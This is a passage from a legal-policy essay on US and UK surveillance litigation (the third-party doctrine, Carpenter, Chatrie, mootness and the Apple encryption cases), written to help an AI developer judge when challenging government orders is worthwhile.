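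*Warshak* binds courts in only four states, but the largest email providers soon required police across the country to get a warrant for the contents of messages, and the Justice Department accepted this. One appeals court's decision became the national rule in practice because companies wanted to follow it.

In May 2015, the Second Circuit held that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records went beyond what the statute allowed, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. Congress ended the bulk collection the next month in the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the Act, phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request those connected with a particular number or similar term. It could also obtain the records of everyone in contact with that number, and of everyone in contact with them. In 2017, orders covering 40 targets produced more than 500 million records, many of them duplicates.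 The NSA gave up the new programme in 2019, and the power expired the next year.

| Rule | What it protects | What the government needs | Weaknesses compared with a constitutional warrant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Financial Privacy Act (1978) | Bank records | Usually a subpoena or written request for relevant records, with notice to the customer | No probable cause; does not bind state police; exempts grand juries |
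| ECPA (1986) | Dialled numbers | A court order based on a lawyer's certificate | No probable cause; the judge does not test the facts |
| ECPA (1986) | Contents of stored email | A warrant for the first 180 days, then a subpoena or lesser order | Protection falls with age; a breach does not by itself exclude the evidence |
| *Warshak* (2010) | Contents of stored email | A warrant | Binding in four states only |
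| USA FREEDOM Act (2015) | Phone records sought for counter-terrorism | A secret court's order, based on reasonable suspicion about a specific term | Lower standard than probable cause; reached contacts of contacts |

### The Supreme Court's retreat

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for four weeks with a GPS device. The justices unanimously ruled against the government, and five of them relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. In two concurring opinions, five justices also wrote that tracking a car for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that the third-party doctrine was "ill suited to the digital age". No company had handed over records in *Jones*, so her remark was dictum, but defence lawyers could see from it that at least one justice wanted to reconsider *Miller* and *Smith*.

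They got the chance six years later, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating robberies of electronics shops, the FBI had obtained months of Timothy Carpenter's location records from phone companies. It did so with an ECPA order, which required reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant, rather than probable cause. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more than dialled numbers or checks. He added that people do not really choose to share them, since a phone produces them whenever it is on and modern life is hard without one. He called the decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

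Tokson (2021), in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*, coded all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* between June 2018 and March 2021. Of these, 399 substantively applied it to a search, and 217 definitively answered whether a search had taken place. In 144 of the 399, or 36 percent, the court admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception without deciding whether a search had taken place. Most of those cases involved the same practice that *Carpenter* had declared unconstitutional. Tokson expected hundreds of defendants to be convicted on such evidence.

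Few judges resisted the decision openly. Tokson found that 29 of the 217 definite rulings applied a strong version of the old doctrine that was hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*, and the proportion fell over time. But judges often distinguished *Carpenter* from the cases before them. When they discussed whether a person had disclosed data automatically or by choice, that factor counted against the defendant 83 percent of the time. *Aftermath of Carpenter*, a summary of the study by the law firm Perkins Coie, adds that federal courts found a search in 22 percent of their rulings and state courts in 61 percent. It suggests that federal judges were more used to the third-party doctrine.

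These figures probably understate the effect of *Carpenter*, because they leave out investigations in which police obtained a warrant and nobody had anything to challenge. The good-faith cases should become rarer as courts finish dealing with searches from before 2018, although they still made up about 30 percent of the total in 2020 and 2021. Even so, a defendant whose lawyer correctly predicted the Supreme Court's change of direction often gained nothing from it.

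The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 phones within 150 metres. Officers then sought two hours of data on nine of those phones, with no limit on location, and finally asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

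Six justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data were too little to count, since even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. When the government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, Kagan answered that Google prompted users repeatedly, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and that nearly everything people do on a phone involves opting in to something. She wrote that people do not lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's own property, and wondered whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

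The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, thought it was invalid because the officers themselves chose which phones to examine more closely. The majority also left the good-faith exception to the lower court. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will lose on that exception, as Warshak did.

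Geofence warrants may already be disappearing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* points out that Google now keeps Location History on users' own devices and can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. But many other companies collect location data. The UNC analysis gives the example of Starbucks, whose app can record where its customers are.

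Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. The majority did not say, and *Miller* still covers bank records. State courts already disagree about police requests to identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase. The law firm Paul, Weiss contrasts a 2023 Colorado decision that required a warrant with a 2025 Pennsylvania decision that did not. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs that users regard as their own even though a company stores them. That comparison gives people who confide in a chatbot a good argument for the same protection, but it is not a holding about chatbots.

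### Did the precedents constrain policy?

The harm that *Miller* and *Smith* have done to Americans' privacy over fifty years is disputed. Kerr (2009) defends the rule in *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine*, though he concedes that the Supreme Court has never offered a clear argument for it. He mainly argues that it keeps the law neutral between old and new technology. A criminal once had to do part of his work in public, where police could watch him without a warrant. Smith, however, could threaten McDonough from his living room because the phone company carried his voice to her. If the Constitution protected everything sent through such intermediaries, careful criminals could use them to hide entire crimes.

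Kerr's second argument is that the rule is clear. An officer can see that a bank holds a record, but cannot easily find out how it got there or what the customer expected. Courts exclude evidence from illegal searches, so officers need to know in advance what counts as a search. Kerr also thinks that people consent to disclosure when they share information, and that critics overlook other protections, such as privacy statutes, legal privileges and the companies' own rights.

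Murphy (2009), in *The Case Against the Case for Third-Party Doctrine*, rejects the neutrality and clarity arguments for the doctrine, as the law professor Richard Epstein had before her. The neutrality argument does seem much weaker for the NSA programme than for one suspect's telephone, since no police force in the 1970s could have followed everyone in the country. The clarity argument is better, because Alito's questions about Amazon and Venmo show how much uncertainty the Court has created by making exceptions.

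There is also a strong argument that the precedents did not constrain policy at all. They defined what the Constitution allowed the government to do, and Congress was free to allow less, as it did in 1978, 1986 and 2015. States could also allow less, and Kerr notes that by 2009 more than a dozen state supreme courts had rejected the doctrine under their own constitutions. Legislatures can also write detailed rules for a new technology and revise them when it changes, and Alito argued in *Chatrie* that they should be mainly responsible for this.

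A constitutional loss changes which rule applies when Congress does nothing. After *Miller*, anyone who wanted bank records protected needed a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature. The Justice Department only had to block a bill, or ask for exceptions in return for its support. If Miller had won, the department would have needed a new court ruling or a constitutional amendment to recover the same power.

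In April 2016, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for stored email of any age, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Three judges had already achieved most of the bill's purpose in *Warshak*, at least where providers were willing to insist on a warrant.

ECPA provides a rough test of the view that lawmakers start from what the courts have said and move only part of the way, because the same Congress dealt with two kinds of information in one Act. The Supreme Court had already ruled that the Constitution did not protect dialled numbers, and Congress let the government obtain them with an order that judges could not refuse. No such ruling existed for the contents of email, and Congress required a warrant for recent emails. This fits the view but is not conclusive, since the contents of a message are usually more private than a phone number and Congress might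 have distinguished between them anyway.

Even if Miller had won, the Court might not have required a warrant. The justices might have recognised his interest in the records and still decided that a valid subpoena was enough. Reform still came after the losses, but they probably made it slower and weaker, and gave investigators a say in the exceptions. A developer should therefore not count A as zero merely because Congress could reverse a loss. It should estimate how likely Congress is to act, how long that would take and how much protection would remain after the bargaining.

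### Data that the government buys

None of the opinions in *Chatrie* deals with data that agencies buy. Data brokers sell location, purchase and browsing records, many of which they get from phone apps and advertisers. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. It reasoned that *Carpenter* concerned records the government had compelled a company to hand over, whereas anybody could buy the brokers' data.

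Both sides can cite Kagan's opinion. She writes that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data, which suggests that a purchase might be different. But she states the holding in terms of police who "access" the data, which an agency does when it buys a file. Congress has not settled the matter. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

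AI makes this gap more important. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the majority worried about tracking so cheap that police could use it on anyone. Agencies that buy large sets of records still need people to read them, link them to names and decide who looks interesting, which has limited how they could use the data. A model such as Claude could do much of that work on the records of millions of people. Where no court has found a search and no statute forbids the purchase, buying and analyzing the records this way is lawful, so a contract permitting "all lawful uses" permits it.

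Anthropic tried to cover the gap left by the doctrine with a contractual restriction on mass surveillance. The Pentagon had a fair point that Congress, not a supplier, should decide what the government may do with data. But the law Anthropic wanted to go beyond came partly from two cases that criminal defendants lost in the 1970s, before Congress could have considered language models.

### What a loser can gain

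Some scholars think lawyers are too afraid of losing. *Winning Through Losing* (2011), by the law professor Douglas NeJaime, looks at *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against gay sex. Gay rights groups used the defeat to raise money and recruit supporters, and they turned to the states. At least 21 new organisations formed there before the Court reversed itself in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), and some of them won new legislation.

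*The Upside of Losing* (Depoorter 2013) makes the argument more general. It contends that a defeat can show the public how badly the law treats someone, and that the resulting backlash can be useful enough to justify a case its sponsors expect to lose. The sponsors should weigh this political benefit against the harm of a bad precedent. In the formula, the benefit reduces the harm of losing. In the earlier example, a good precedent was worth $10 million and a bad one cost $20 million, so the developer needed a 69 percent chance of winning. If publicity from a loss were worth $5 million, a 64 percent chance would be enough.

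That is a modest change, even on a fairly generous estimate. The benefit is also uncertain, and it may go to someone other than the plaintiff. Depoorter notes that the sponsor of a case may gain from a defeat that leaves the plaintiff with nothing. After *Bowers*, people in many states lived under sodomy laws for another 17 years. *Miller* did lead to a statute, but Miller himself did not benefit from it.

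A party that loses in court can gain public support only if the public finds out about the case. In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor, without individual warrants, the communications of customers it believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused and argued that the order violated the Fourth Amendment. It lost before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, complied when the government sought fines starting at $250,000 a day, and appealed. In August 2008 the surveillance court of review ruled against it, holding that foreign intelligence surveillance of this kind did not need a warrant.

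Yahoo's case shows how much a secret defeat can harm a company, although the case did not depend on the third-party doctrine. While the appeal was pending, Congress debated and passed a longer-lasting version of the surveillance law, and the public did not know that a company was challenging the old one. The court of review published a redacted opinion in 2009 without Yahoo's name, which became public only in 2013. Other companies could read that a provider had lost, but Yahoo could not use its own experience to campaign for a change in the law. A developer challenging a classified order should expect little sympathy if it loses and should ask early for permission to publish whatever it can.

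*State v. Loomis* (2016) was a public loss with a small gain. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. Its maker treated the way it weighed factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the software produced it. He also objected that it relied on data about groups and took his sex into account.

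The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, partly because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Any report containing a score must include a warning about its limits, including the secrecy of the method and studies suggesting that it might wrongly rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The warnings might make some judges more careful, but Loomis had asked to be sentenced without the score, and the decision gave every trial judge in Wisconsin permission to use such scores.

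## Checking whether the court will reach the question

Miller, Smith and Loomis lost, but a court answered their questions. A challenger can spend years on a case that ends before any court decides the main question, so the formula for deciding whether to sue includes q, the probability of a decision. Cases usually end without that decision for reasons a careful litigant can often foresee: the government withdraws, the rules change, or Congress or official secrecy prevents judges from ruling.

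### When the government withdraws

On 2 December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone used by one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, but could not unlock it. The phone imposed delays after wrong passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten. In the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016), magistrate judge Sheri Pym told Apple to help the FBI bypass both features, for example by supplying software that would run only on that phone. Prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple replied that the Act gave Pym no such power and that forcing it to write code would violate its freedom of speech.

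Apple was already fighting a similar request in Brooklyn, where drug agents wanted to open the iPhone of Jun Feng, a methamphetamine suspect. In at least 70 earlier cases, Apple had been willing to unlock a phone if a court ordered it, and in this one it had given prosecutors technical wording for the order. But the magistrate judge insisted on hearing Apple's view of the law first, and on 29 February 2016 he refused the request (*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, Orenstein, 2016). He held that a court could not use the All Writs Act to grant a power that Congress had considered and not adopted. He also found that the government had not justified burdening a company with so little connection to the crime.

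The Brooklyn case had nearly ended four months earlier, when Feng pleaded guilty. Orenstein asked why he should still decide it, and the government answered that it was still investigating Feng's associates. Apple wanted a decision too, because a dozen such disputes were pending around the country.

Neither case reached an appeals court. On 21 March, the day before Pym was due to hear arguments, prosecutors told her that an outside company had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. The method worked, and on 29 March Pym cancelled her order and denied both sides' motions as moot (*Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). The government had asked a district judge to overturn Orenstein's ruling, but in April someone supplied Feng's passcode. The judge then denied the application as moot (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*). The Los Angeles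 Times reported in *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed by poor FBI* (2018) that Farook's phone contained only information about his work.

Many people suspected that the FBI had been able to open the phone all along. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) found no evidence of this and concluded that officials had told Congress and the court the truth as they knew it. But the FBI had not searched very hard for a way in. The head of one technical unit knew that a vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution, but did not ask it to finish until the days around the court filing. When the vendor succeeded, the head of the unit responsible for the phone asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" He was annoyed because the case against Apple could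 not continue.

The FBI had what one of its senior officials called the "poster child" for its campaign against encryption. But it lost the chance to set a precedent because its legal argument depended on needing Apple's help, and a third party made that help unnecessary. A government that tried to force an AI developer to modify a model could lose its case in the same way if another supplier's model turned out to meet its needs.

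Withdrawal worked out better for a British campaign group. From 2015 the Home Office, the interior ministry, used software to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. Nationality affected the colour, and officials examined red applications more closely and refused more of them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, working with the legal group Foxglove, argued that this was unlawful race discrimination and that the software reinforced its own results, since past refusals made a nationality look riskier. In August 2020, before the court could hear the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but did not accept that the tool was unlawful.

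Visa applicants got most of what a judgment could have given them, and got it sooner. But no court decided when a government may use nationality in such an algorithm or how much it must disclose about one. By 2023 another group, the Public Law Project, was challenging a Home Office algorithm that flagged suspected sham marriages, and the group had no ruling from 2020 to cite.

### When the rules change

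Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1990s, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995 with EFF's help, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that source code is a form of speech. In late 1996 she held the State Department's export rules unconstitutional, but the government was already moving encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules and win again.

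In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one, holding that the rules gave officials too much freedom to block publication in advance. The ruling would have been binding precedent in nine western states, but in September the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed the rules, letting people publish most encryption source code online as long as they notified the government. The appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein challenged what remained of the rules, but government lawyers said they did not intend to enforce them against research like his. In 2003 Patel dismissed the case, inviting him to return if officials made a concrete threat.

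Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide Microsoft's dispute over emails stored abroad. In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant under a 1986 privacy statute for a drug suspect's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. The company handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, and it agreed to a contempt finding so that it could appeal. In 2016 the Second Circuit ruled that the statute did not authorise warrants for emails stored abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Less than four weeks later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the justices declared the case moot and vacated the Second Circuit's ruling.

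Microsoft had supported the CLOUD Act, which let providers contest some requests that conflicted with foreign law and created a system of agreements between governments. Both sides faced a real chance of losing in the Supreme Court, which probably made them more willing to compromise.

Bernstein and Microsoft faced different risks. Congress could settle Microsoft's statutory question in either side's favor. It could not have overridden a constitutional ruling for Bernstein, but the Commerce Department could avoid such a ruling by giving him most of what he wanted. A developer should therefore watch for bills if its argument is purely statutory, and for government concessions if its argument is constitutional.

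### When Congress or secrecy closes the door

In January 2006, EFF sued the phone company AT&T on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers, alleging that it had let the NSA copy their internet traffic without warrants. Mark Klein, a retired technician, supplied documents about a locked room in a San Francisco building where, he said, AT&T sent copies of the traffic. The government joined the case and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The privilege can sometimes end a case, but Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss this one because officials had already admitted to some warrantless surveillance.

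While AT&T and the government appealed, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. The act required courts to dismiss lawsuits against companies that had helped with the surveillance if the attorney general certified, for example, that officials had assured the companies in writing that it was lawful. Walker dismissed *Hepting* in 2009, the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

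The immunity did not cover the government, so in September 2008 EFF sued the NSA on behalf of Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers. A judge dismissed *Jewel v. NSA* in 2010 because the complaint could have come from almost anyone, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the government confirmed many details of its programmes but still would not say whose messages it had collected. In 2015 and 2019 the trial judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not prove their own injury without secret evidence. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2021, in a short unpublished decision, and the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in June 2022. By then EFF had been litigating for more than sixteen years, and the courts had not decided whether copying the traffic violated its clients' Fourth Amendment rights.

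People who suspect that an agency is using an AI model to sift their personal data would face the same obstacle as Jewel. A developer that receives an order does not face it, because the developer knows about the order and can show how obeying it would harm the company. In disputes over classified work, the company is therefore often the only party that can get a court to rule, even when its customers have more to lose.

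### When a withdrawn case survives

An American court can sometimes still hear a case after the government stops doing what the plaintiff complained about. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. According to his complaint, two FBI agents there told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he would inform on members of his mosque. He refused. He says authorities in the United Arab Emirates later held and interrogated him for 106 days at the FBI's request. Fikre sued in 2013, according to Becket's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre*, and in 2016 the government took him off the list and argued that his case was moot.

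In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a government that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must, like any other defendant, prove that the conduct cannot "reasonably be expected to recur". An official had declared that the government would not put Fikre back on the No Fly List based on "currently available information". The Court found this insufficient because it covered only his past conduct, and he might be relisted for doing similar things in future. The government could meet the standard without admitting that it had been wrong.

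In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit relied on *Fikre* to revive another traveller's challenge, brought by a former airman, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*. The decision might also have given Legion LegalTech an argument for continuing to litigate after Commerce lifted the June 2026 export order without promising not to issue another. But the rule doesn't help when an outsider ends the dispute, as the FBI's vendor did, and courts are much more willing to believe that a legislature will not re-enact a law it has repealed. Fikre's own victory came more than ten years after he sued, and it was provisional because the government could try again with better evidence. It allowed his case to continue without deciding whether the government had treated him lawfully.

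When a case becomes moot on appeal by chance, as in *Camreta*, courts usually vacate the ruling below. They usually leave it in place when the parties settled, as in *Bonner Mall*. According to the National Law Journal (2006), courts also generally vacate the ruling if the winner ended the case, but not if the loser did, because a winner should not be able to protect its victory from review. Microsoft's victory was vacated because Congress changed the law while the government was still appealing.

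Before *Bonner Mall*, a losing party could often pay its opponent to join in a request to erase the ruling. Public Justice, in *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership*, describes this as wealthy, repeat litigants "effectively buying and destroying judicial decisions". Government officials also have a motive to erase rulings. Puerto Rico's justice secretary told the First Circuit that erasing an antitrust ruling was an "essential component" of her decision to settle, because she would otherwise have to enforce the law under it. The D.C. Circuit (2005) refused such a request in an unpublished order, quoting *Bonner Mall*. The Supreme Court still lets an appeals court send the case back for the trial judge to consider cancelling the judgment.

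The third rule concerns who pays the legal fees. Virginia used to suspend the driving licences of people who had not paid court fees. A group of drivers sued and won a preliminary injunction, but before the trial the state legislature repealed the law and ordered officials to reinstate the licences. Federal law lets the "prevailing party" in a civil rights case recover its legal fees from the other side. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the drivers had not prevailed, because a preliminary injunction is temporary and no court had conclusively decided their claims. The vote was seven to two, with Justices Jackson and Sotomayor dissenting, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lackey v. Stinnie*. The Harvard Law Review's *Civil Rights Attorney’s Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025) points out that the appeals courts had unanimously ruled the other way. The plaintiffs "drove the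 law's repeal", as Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Lackey v. Stinnie and What It Means* (2025) puts it, but they still had to pay their own legal costs.

The statute in *Lackey* mainly covers suits against state and local officials, so it matters to someone challenging a state's use of AI. People suing the federal government usually have to rely on another fees statute, which also uses the term "prevailing party" and generally excludes companies with more than 500 employees or a net worth above $7 million. Anthropic is too large to qualify. A small supplier might qualify, but it would probably recover nothing if the government gave in after a preliminary injunction.

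Together, these rules give a government good reason to withdraw a weak measure early.

| When the government gives in | What happens to the rulings | Whether the challenger can recover fees |
|---|---|---|
| Before any ruling | There are none | Normally not |
| After a preliminary injunction | The judge's reasoning may persuade other courts | Not under *Lackey*, if the case becomes moot |
| After losing a final judgment, during its own appeal | The judgment usually stands | Often, if a fees statute applies |
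| After winning, during the challenger's appeal | The court may vacate the government's victory | Normally not |

For example, the Pentagon could have dropped the section 3252 designation at any time between Lin's injunction in March 2026 and her final judgment in August. If it had also promised not to repeat the designation, it might have avoided most of her findings. Instead, it kept litigating, and Lin issued a detailed judgment against it.

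Officials who discover a mistake should correct it promptly, and they might hesitate if doing so meant paying the other side's lawyers. The drivers in Virginia got their licences back because legislators changed their minds. But someone has to pay for the lawsuit that prompts the correction, and after *Lackey* fewer lawyers will be able to afford to bring one.

### Apple and the British order

Apple's more recent dispute with the British government is still undecided. Much about it is secret, and the order at issue has changed. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to provide access to users' data. It covered Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys that Apple does not hold. The notice applied to users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal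 against Home Office backdoor*. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for surveillance cases.

In April 2025, the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the existence of the claim secret. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim. The tribunal wanted to hear as much as possible in public, so it told the government and Apple to agree on "assumed facts" that would let the lawyers argue about a notice without anyone confirming that it existed. The American courts in *Jewel* had no comparable arrangement.

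The American government then intervened, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Press reports in October described a new notice limited to British users. On 6 October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, suggested to Computer Weekly that Apple might have doubted it could defeat the narrower order. American users were protected through diplomacy, but British customers still could not use the feature.

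The campaigners' claim continued without Apple (Privacy International, *PI Apple TCN Challenge*), and in July 2026 Apple brought a second claim. The government still refused to confirm or deny that it had issued a notice. On 19 November the three judges hearing both claims rejected its reasons (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice, which was meant to be secret. The government had also let Apple discuss it with the US vice-president and attorney general.

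The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can hear two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public: that the power does not extend to interception outside Britain, and that the government cannot use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The campaigners' hearing has slipped from early 2026 to December 2026 and now to the first half of 2027. The government could still prevent a ruling by withdrawing or settling, which the tribunal has acknowledged the government may do to protect its secrecy policy, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

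A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice simply requires Apple to keep helping the police as it has for years, and that such decisions should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". The Pentagon said much the same about Anthropic. This is a reasonable argument for a public law on encryption, but a less convincing defence of a secret order.

### Whether an undecided ending is a failure

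Apple had little reason to regret how the case ended in 2016. It never wrote the software, and it might well have lost if the court had decided the question, since Pym had already ruled against it once. It could also cite Orenstein's opinion in later cases. The FBI got into the phone but lost its most sympathetic test case. Other companies were worse off, because a small firm that receives a similar order today must pay to argue the same question from the beginning.

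Encryption users did better than Apple. The relaxed export rules applied nationwide, whereas the Ninth Circuit's opinion would have bound courts only in the West. Online banking and messaging now depend on encryption that people once needed permission to export. But an agency can tighten its own rules again. If the government barred a researcher from publishing an AI model's weights, the researcher could cite Patel's opinions and *Junger v. Daley* (2000). In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, then sent the case back because the rules had changed. Neither would settle the matter, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read weights in the same way, so it is harder to argue that weights are speech.

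*Hepting* and *Jewel* are much harder to defend as successes. The plaintiffs did not get damages, an order against the NSA or even an official answer about their own messages. The publicity may have helped the campaign that led to the 2015 reforms, but Snowden's documents contributed far more.

These cases suggest judging a lawsuit that ends without a ruling by how easily the government can take similar action again. The Home Office had to stop using its visa tool and design another, which took time and invited scrutiny, but the Commerce Department could replace its June export order with a single letter. An informal withdrawal is worth much less when officials can reverse it that easily.

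### Warning signs and countermeasures

Some disputes are likely to disappear before judgment, and a developer can check for this before it pays for a lawsuit.

| Warning sign | Example | What the challenger can do |
|---|---|---|
| The government's case depends on a need that someone else might meet | Farook's iPhone | Seek an early ruling on legal power, before the facts change |
| The government can narrow or reissue the order quickly | The two British notices | Add plaintiffs affected in different ways; demand a binding undertaking |
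| An agency is rewriting the rules, or Congress has a bill | Bernstein; Microsoft | Add a constitutional claim; lobby for acceptable terms |
| The proof of injury is secret | *Jewel* | Find a plaintiff that received the order; ask the court to proceed on assumed facts |
| The dispute will expire soon | The girl in *Camreta* | Ask for a faster schedule; claim damages |

A claim for damages can keep a case alive after the government withdraws an order, because the withdrawal does not repair the harm already done. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a Georgia college had dropped the speech policy that two students were challenging. The Supreme Court let the case continue because a student had asked for nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar. Such claims work well against cities and state colleges, but the federal government is generally immune from damages for violating the Constitution,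 and courts rarely let people sue its officials personally. One exception is a statute protecting religious freedom, which allowed Muslim men in *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020) to keep suing FBI agents after the government told them they could fly again.

Having several plaintiffs can keep a case alive if the government makes a deal with one of them. The British campaigners' claim survived when Apple dropped its own, and their clients did not depend on Apple's view of the narrower notice. In the United States, a class action can continue after the named plaintiff's claim ends if the judge has already approved the class. A challenge to an order like the one in June could include a foreign employee, an overseas customer and an American company that employs foreigners, so that an exemption for one would leave the others with a claim. However, a court may refuse to add parties, as the British tribunal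 did when it refused to let WhatsApp join either case. Extra plaintiffs also do not help if the government withdraws the order completely.

American courts will sometimes decide a case that is already over if the dispute was too short for a court to resolve in time and the same party is likely to face it again. Apple made this argument in Brooklyn, though Orenstein did not need to rely on it. A developer that expects further orders lasting a few weeks each could also use it, but would need evidence, such as officials' statements, that another order is likely.

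A developer can also ask the government to promise in writing not to repeat the measure, and to let the judge put the promise in an order. The promise should cover future models and similar conduct. The assurance in *Fikre* failed because it dealt only with the past. If officials agree, the case will probably become moot, but the developer will have a promise it can enforce. If they refuse, the developer can offer the refusal as evidence that they might repeat the measure.

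## Settling to keep a question open, and writing terms that last

Either the government or its opponent can end a case to avoid a ruling it fears. A party that expects to lose on a point that matters to many others can settle, leaving them free to argue it later in a better case. Three civil rights cases ended this way shortly before the Supreme Court was due to hear them, and in one, outsiders paid most of the cost.

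### Paying to keep a case out of the Supreme Court

In 1989 the school board of Piscataway, New Jersey, had to lay off one of two teachers who had started work on the same day. Sharon Taxman was white and Debra Williams was black. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Williams was the only black teacher in her department and half the students were minorities, so the board kept her for the sake of diversity. Taxman argued that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in employment. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, ruled for her in 1996. The board appealed to the Supreme Court against the advice of some civil rights advocates, Education Week (1997) reported.

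The advocates disliked the facts of the case because Taxman had lost a job she already held and the board was not trying to correct any past discrimination of its own. The Los Angeles Times, in *Civil Rights Leaders Pay to Settle Key Bias Case*, reported that a ruling for her could have stopped nearly all employers, public and private, from considering race in hiring, promotions and layoffs. Hugh Price, president of the Urban League, said that "a bad case could have made dreadful law".

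In November 1997 Taxman and the board settled for $433,500. Civil rights groups had raised $308,000 of it over several months, and the board paid the rest. Education Week named the NAACP Legal Defense Fund as a prime mover. The board's lawyer said the groups had been discussing a contribution since June, when the Court agreed to hear the case. The Court dismissed the case on 2 December, six weeks before the scheduled argument.

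*Justice for Sale*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, objected that the Court's power to choose its questions was "now for sale on the open market". It asked what would have stopped Taxman from inviting a higher bid from opponents of affirmative action. The worry is fair, but Galanter's car manufacturers had long done much the same by paying off the dealers with the best cases. The civil rights groups differed mainly in being outsiders to the case and in being open about what they were doing.

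Outsiders can work out roughly what such a payment is worth to them. Suppose the question will return to the court in a later case whatever they do. If p₁ is the chance of a good ruling in the present case and p₂ is the chance in the later one, replacing the present case with the later one is worth

(p₂ − p₁)(R + A)

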